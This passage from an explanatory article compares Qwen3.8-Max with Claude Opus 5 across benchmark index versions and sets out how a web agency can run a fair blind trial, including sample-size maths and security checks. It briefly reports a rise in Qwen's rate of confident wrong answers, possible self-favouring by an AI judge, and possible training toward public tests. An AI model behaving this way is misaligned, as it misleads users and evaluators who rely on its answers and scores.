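| AA-Omniscience | Answers 3,000 factual questions or admits it doesn't know | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench | Completes technical jobs through a command line | 10% |
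| CritPt | Solves hard physics problems | 10% |
| HLE-Diamond | Answers 1,000 very hard academic questions | 10% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Carries out tasks across simulated business apps | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | 5% |

Only a quarter of the score comes from coding, and the coding tests check whether software works. A model could therefore build web pages that people like and still score poorly here.

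The ten-point gap is too large to be explained by small differences between the two runs. The snapshot's run used Terminal-Bench 4.1 and Claude's used 4.0, but that test makes up only 10 percent of the index, so even a 20-percentage-point change in a model's result would move the index by two points.

The graders' favouritism might also explain the gap. AI models judge part of AA-Briefcase by comparing two submissions, and since September one of the three judges has been Claude Opus 5 itself. Artificial Analysis uses judges from three different companies to limit this problem. A lead of 100 rating points on AA-Briefcase adds only 0.75 points to the index, so even a strongly biased judge could account for little of the gap.

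By late November, the median score among models in the same price class was 44, according to Artificial Analysis, so Claude Opus 5 (Max) had become average for its class and the snapshot was well below average.

### Why one model has several index scores

The Decoder gives the August model an index score of 56, and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gives it 58. The scores most likely differ because Artificial Analysis regraded every model on 6 August, between the two reports.

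In that update, version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis replaced the AI graders on three tests with a newer model and corrected grading errors on a fourth (Artificial Analysis, 2026). One of the replaced graders was an older Qwen model. Scores rose slightly overall, and most models moved by less than a point. The update notes don't mention Qwen3.8-Max, but other models' scores also rose. Claude Opus 5 went from 61, the figure in *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, to 63, and Kimi K3 went from 57 to 60. Rounding can exaggerate such changes, since a rise from 56.4 to 57.6 appears as one from 56 to 58.

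Later versions changed the tests themselves, and the scores fell sharply:

| Index version | Claude Opus 5 (Max) | Alibaba's model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1, until 6 August | 61 | 56 (August model, hosted) | 5 |
| 4.1.1, from 6 August | 63 | 58 (August model, hosted) | 5 |
| 4.3, September | 51 | 40 (August model, downloadable weights) | 11 |
| 5.0.1 and 5.0.2, from November | 44 | 34 (September snapshot) | 10 |

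Claude lost 19 points between August and November although Anthropic had not changed it. Anyone who compared the August model's 58 with the snapshot's 34 would wrongly conclude that Alibaba's update had made the model much worse. Only scores from the same or nearly the same version are comparable.

The gap between the two companies' models roughly doubled as the tests became harder. Artificial Analysis (2026) said version 4.2 doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40 percent, to make it harder for companies to train for them. Version 4.3 raised the share to 45 percent. The larger gap could mean that Alibaba's model had benefited more than Claude from familiar public tests. It could equally mean that Claude performs better on difficult work, and we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

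The choice of tests also affected the results. The August model had come first, with 51.3 percent, on 𝜏³-Banking, in which an AI agent handles requests from simulated bank customers. Artificial Analysis dropped that test in version 4.3 and dropped GDPval-AA, another test on which the model did especially well, in version 5. The 40 points in its announcement of version 4.3 are also for the text-only weights, which can't read the page images that other models receive in some of the tests.

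### Office work, images and conversation

GDPval-AA has 220 tasks from economically important occupations. A model can take up to 250 steps on each task and produces files such as reports and spreadsheets. AI judges then compare two models' files for the same task, and these comparisons determine the models' ratings.

The August model scored 1,739, 468 points more than Qwen3.7-Max and 54 more than Kimi K3. Claude Opus 5 (Max) scored between 1,846 and 1,861, depending on the date of the report. If these ratings work like Arena's, a lead of 107 points means the judges would prefer Claude's files about 65 percent of the time. That is a clear advantage, unlike the September lead on the web-design board.

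On Arena's other leaderboards, the August model ranked second in Vision Arena, where people ask questions about images, with 1,301 points to Claude Fable 5's 1,315. Alibaba says it ranked fifth in Text Arena. The strong Vision Arena result fits Alibaba's statement that it trained the model to inspect rendered pages.

In early August, Claude Opus 5 (Max) ranked ahead of Kimi K3 (Max), and Qwen3.8-Max ranked behind both, on Code Arena WebDev and the Intelligence Index. Qwen3.8-Max was also a large improvement on Qwen3.7-Max, both on Code Arena WebDev and in the other tests. In September, voters rated Qwen3.8-Max-0902's web pages about as highly as Claude's, but it scored well behind Claude on the index, which covers a wider range of work.

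### Alibaba's coding results

Qwen published results for the August model on a dozen coding tests. In one of them, SWE-bench Pro, models fix problems and add features in real software projects. Alibaba corrected some faulty tasks and ran all the models on the corrected set, which makes the comparison fairer, but the scores may not match those published elsewhere. Qwen3.8-Max scored 67.7, slightly below Claude Opus 4.8 at 69.2 and well below Claude Fable 5 at 80.0.

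Qwen's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is weaker evidence. Alibaba ran its own model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with a limit of five hours per task. It took the Opus 4.8 score from Artificial Analysis, which uses a different tool and normally allows two hours. The test has 89 tasks, so the two-point lead amounts to about two tasks. The extra time or the different tool could have produced the lead.

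On NL2Repo-Bench, which requires a model to write a whole software project from a description, Qwen3.8-Max scored 55.9 and Opus 4.8 scored 69.4. Opus 4.8 also led on Alibaba's in-house test of software engineering, by 84.0 to 80.7. But Qwen3.8-Max beat it by 30 points on QwenReactBench, the in-house test of React projects. So even by Alibaba's own measurements, its model was stronger at front-end work than at software engineering in general. Comparing the September web-design ranking with the index shows the same pattern.

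None of these figures compares Alibaba's model with Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says Opus 5 more than doubled Opus 4.8's performance on Frontier-Bench, a test of difficult technical tasks, so a model that roughly matches Opus 4.8 may be some way behind Opus 5.

### What got worse

Qwen3.8-Max scored higher than Qwen3.7-Max on every test in Alibaba's table. The Decoder reported two independent tests on which it scored lower.

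The more serious decline was on AA-Omniscience, where the overall score fell by 10 points. Both models answered about 31 percent of the questions correctly, but the hallucination rate rose from 23 to 40 percent. This rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, and it measures how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. The figures work out roughly as follows for every 100 questions:

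| | Correct | Wrong | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 31 | 16 | 53 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 31 | 28 | 41 |

The newer model answered no more questions correctly than the old one but gave wrong answers far more often. A combined score can easily hide such a change. With the current weights, a 17-point rise in the hallucination rate lowers the Intelligence Index by less than one point.

In web design, the danger is that the model invents content. A model that fills a salon's page with plausible opening hours or a made-up cancellation policy may win votes from people who can't check them. A team that plans to publish a generated page should compare every factual statement on it with the material it gave the model.

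The other decline was two points on AA-LCR, which tests whether a model can combine information from very long texts. Alibaba's table shows gains on two other tests of long texts, so this drop may not reflect a general weakness.

### Setting up a trial

These tests can't show which model will do a web agency's own work better, but the agency can find out by trying both on its own requests under the same conditions. In an article on the September release, van Weelie recommends such a trial, with both models given the same repository tasks, tool sequences and visual documents. Van Weelie would start with long coding tasks, work that uses several tools, and charts or documents, because Alibaba claims to have improved the model in those areas.

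The agency should draw requests at random from its recent work, because someone picking them by hand will probably choose too many memorable or unusually difficult jobs. A random sample should include changes to existing sites as well as new pages, in roughly the proportions in which customers request them. The agency can rehearse the procedure on ten or so extra requests and exclude those from the results.

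**Model versions and settings.** The trial should use the dated name, qwen3.8-max-0902, so that the version can't change midway. Alibaba and Anthropic have both since released newer models, and an agency choosing now should consider including Qwen4-Max and Claude Opus 5.5. The trial should also use the effort setting the agency would pay for, since there is little point in testing Claude at "Max" if the budget allows only "High".

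When testing Claude, the agency should also record which model produced each page. Anthropic's safety filters block certain cybersecurity requests, and in Claude Code the older Opus 4.8 answers them instead by default. Without that record, the agency may attribute Opus 4.8's work to Opus 5.

Both models should have the same files, instructions, time limit and means of viewing the page. This is hard to arrange because a tool can suit one model better than another. On one coding test, Alibaba tried its model in two tools and published the better result. An agency can use one tool for both models or let each use the tool that suits it best, but it should decide before it sees any results.

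**Hiding the names.** A colleague who isn't judging the pages, or a short script, can publish each pair under neutral addresses and remove any comments that name the model. Reviewers should see the pages only when both are complete, so that speed doesn't affect their judgement. The model on the left should vary at random, since Arena has found that some of its voters favour that side.

**Recording the outcome.** For each page, reviewers should record whether they would accept it as it is, accept it after repairs or reject it, because they might prefer one page to another even when both are unusable. Whoever makes the repairs should note how long they take. The agency should also log the waiting time and the cost of tokens. Artificial Analysis measured a wait of about 106 seconds before the snapshot begins its answer, and about 23 seconds for Claude Opus 5 (Max).

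The cost of extra repairs can easily outweigh the difference in price. In the website example used to compare prices, using the Qwen model saved $2.19 per site. If an employee costs $60 an hour, a little over two minutes of extra repairs cancels that saving. The most useful single figure is therefore the total cost per accepted page, including tokens, labour and rejected attempts.

### How many comparisons a team needs

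Suppose reviewers truly prefer one model's pages 60 percent of the time. That corresponds to a lead of about 70 points on Arena's scale. The number of paired comparisons needed to detect a true preference rate p is approximately:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of declaring a winner between two equal models to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real preference, which is called its power. For p = 0.6, the top of the fraction is 1.392 and the bottom is 0.1. Squaring the fraction gives 193.8, so the trial needs 194 comparisons.

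| True preference | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 50.4% | about 105,000 |

The last row shows the preference implied by the snapshot's three-point lead. At ten minutes per comparison, reviewers would need 17,500 hours to confirm it. A trial with 194 comparisons would take them about 32 hours, and the two models' work would cost about $900 at the prices in the website example.

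These numbers include only comparisons where reviewers pick a winner. If reviewers are undecided in a quarter of cases, as voters were in WebDev Arena, the agency needs about 260 requests to get 194 decisions.

A smaller trial can still reveal a large difference, such as one model winning 25 of 30 comparisons. But the agency would learn little from a result of 18 to 12, because the margin of error is 18 percentage points and the true preference rate could be anywhere from 42 to 78 percent.

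An agency attracted by the Qwen model's lower token prices may only need to know that its reviewers don't prefer Claude in 60 percent or more of comparisons. If the two models are equally good, about 200 comparisons give an 80 percent chance of ruling out a preference that large. The agency should set this limit before the trial, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that the models are equal.

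Acceptance rates need a slightly different calculation, based only on the requests where reviewers accept one model's page and reject the other's. Suppose reviewers accept both pages for 130 of 200 requests and neither page for 30. For the other 40, they accept only Claude's page 25 times and only Qwen's 15 times. Claude's acceptance rate is then 77.5 percent and Qwen's is 72.5 percent. But two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as 25 to 15 about 15 percent of the time, so the trial hasn't established that Claude is better.

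### Security and accessibility checks

Someone with technical knowledge should separately check the pages for faults that a visual comparison misses, again without knowing which model made them.

For security, the checker can begin with five tests:

- Enter a harmless piece of code in every text field. If the page runs it, an attacker could do the same with harmful code.
- Search the files that the browser receives for passwords and secret keys.
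- Log in as one customer and change the booking number in the page's address. Another customer's booking should not open.
- Send an impossible booking, such as one with a negative price, directly to the server. Checks in the browser alone are easy to bypass.
- Look up every software library that the model added. It should exist, come from a known source and have no serious unresolved vulnerabilities.

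The third and fourth tests apply only to sites with accounts or a server. Claude may be of limited use as the tester because Anthropic's filters for Opus 5 block penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses).

Checking accessibility takes a few minutes per page. The checker should try to complete a booking using only the keyboard and watch whether the page shows which button is selected. A screen reader should announce each date and form field in words that make sense. The widely used Web Content Accessibility Guidelines call for a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 between normal text and its background. Automated tools measure contrast well, but they can't judge whether a button's label would make sense to a blind customer.

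The page should also work at different screen sizes. One of Anthropic's early customers reported that Opus 5 opened its own pages at desktop and phone widths, found a checkout button that was off the screen, and fixed it. Anthropic chose which testimonials to publish, so this is weak evidence of how often the model does this. It is easy to check a page by hand at the same two widths.

The agency then has to decide how much a hidden fault should count. It could sensibly follow two of the tests in the Intelligence Index. FrontierCode gives no credit for a code change that fails an essential check, and AutomationBench-AA gives none for a task in which the model breaks a safety rule, however much of the task it completed. Similarly, the agency could reject any page that leaks customer data, even if every reviewer preferred its design.

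Detecting rare faults requires checking many pages. If a checker finds no security holes in 30 pages, the true rate could still be as high as about 10 percent. After 194 clean pages, the upper limit is about 1.5 percent.

### What to ask about data

A trial on real requests may send customer names, unpublished designs or private code to another company. The agency should remove what the models don't need and get answers to several questions before it starts:

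- How long does the provider keep requests, answers and cached text?
- Can it use them to train models, and can its staff read them?
- In which country does it process and store them?
- Do the same terms cover the coding tool, the built-in web search and the API?
- How can a customer have the data deleted?

Anthropic says that Opus 5 has no data retention requirements for general access, so customers can use the model without agreeing to have their data stored. Anthropic may still keep some requests for a time, so the contract still matters.

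Artificial Analysis also lists three API providers for Claude Opus 5 but only Alibaba Cloud for the September snapshot. Anyone may host the August model's weights under their licence, and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* points out that developers can therefore look for a host that keeps no customer data. An agency that can't accept Alibaba's terms could test the August weights with such a host, but that model is older and text-only.

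Arena's site is unsuitable for such a trial because Arena shares some conversation data with model developers and chooses which models appear in anonymous battles.

### How a trial goes wrong

The most common mistake is probably stopping as soon as one model is ahead. If a team checks the results at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, its risk of declaring a false winner rises from 5 to about 14 percent. The team can avoid this increase by choosing the number of comparisons beforehand and completing them all.

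Another mistake is to treat many votes on a few pages as independent. Ten reviewers who each judge the same 20 pairs produce 200 votes, but if one page has a broken menu, most reviewers will vote against it for the same reason. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between votes on the same pair, the 200 votes carry about as much information as 54 independent ones. A better test uses 200 different requests, each judged by one reviewer, with a second opinion on a small sample to see how often reviewers disagree.

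Measuring too many things causes a similar problem. If an agency compares two equally good models on ten unrelated measures, it has a 40 percent chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. It should choose one main measure in advance, such as the total cost per accepted page, and use the others to help explain the result.

Prompts can also bias the result. An agency that has used Claude for a year has probably adjusted its instructions to suit Claude, which puts a new model at a disadvantage. The comparison is fairer if someone has a fixed amount of time, perhaps two hours per model, to adapt the instructions using the rehearsal requests.

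Finally, a good overall win rate can hide poor results on one kind of work. The Qwen model might win most comparisons on new landing pages but lose most on changes to existing sites. If 194 comparisons are split evenly between the two, each half has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large difference but not a slight one. If the difference is large, the agency can use a different model for each kind of work.
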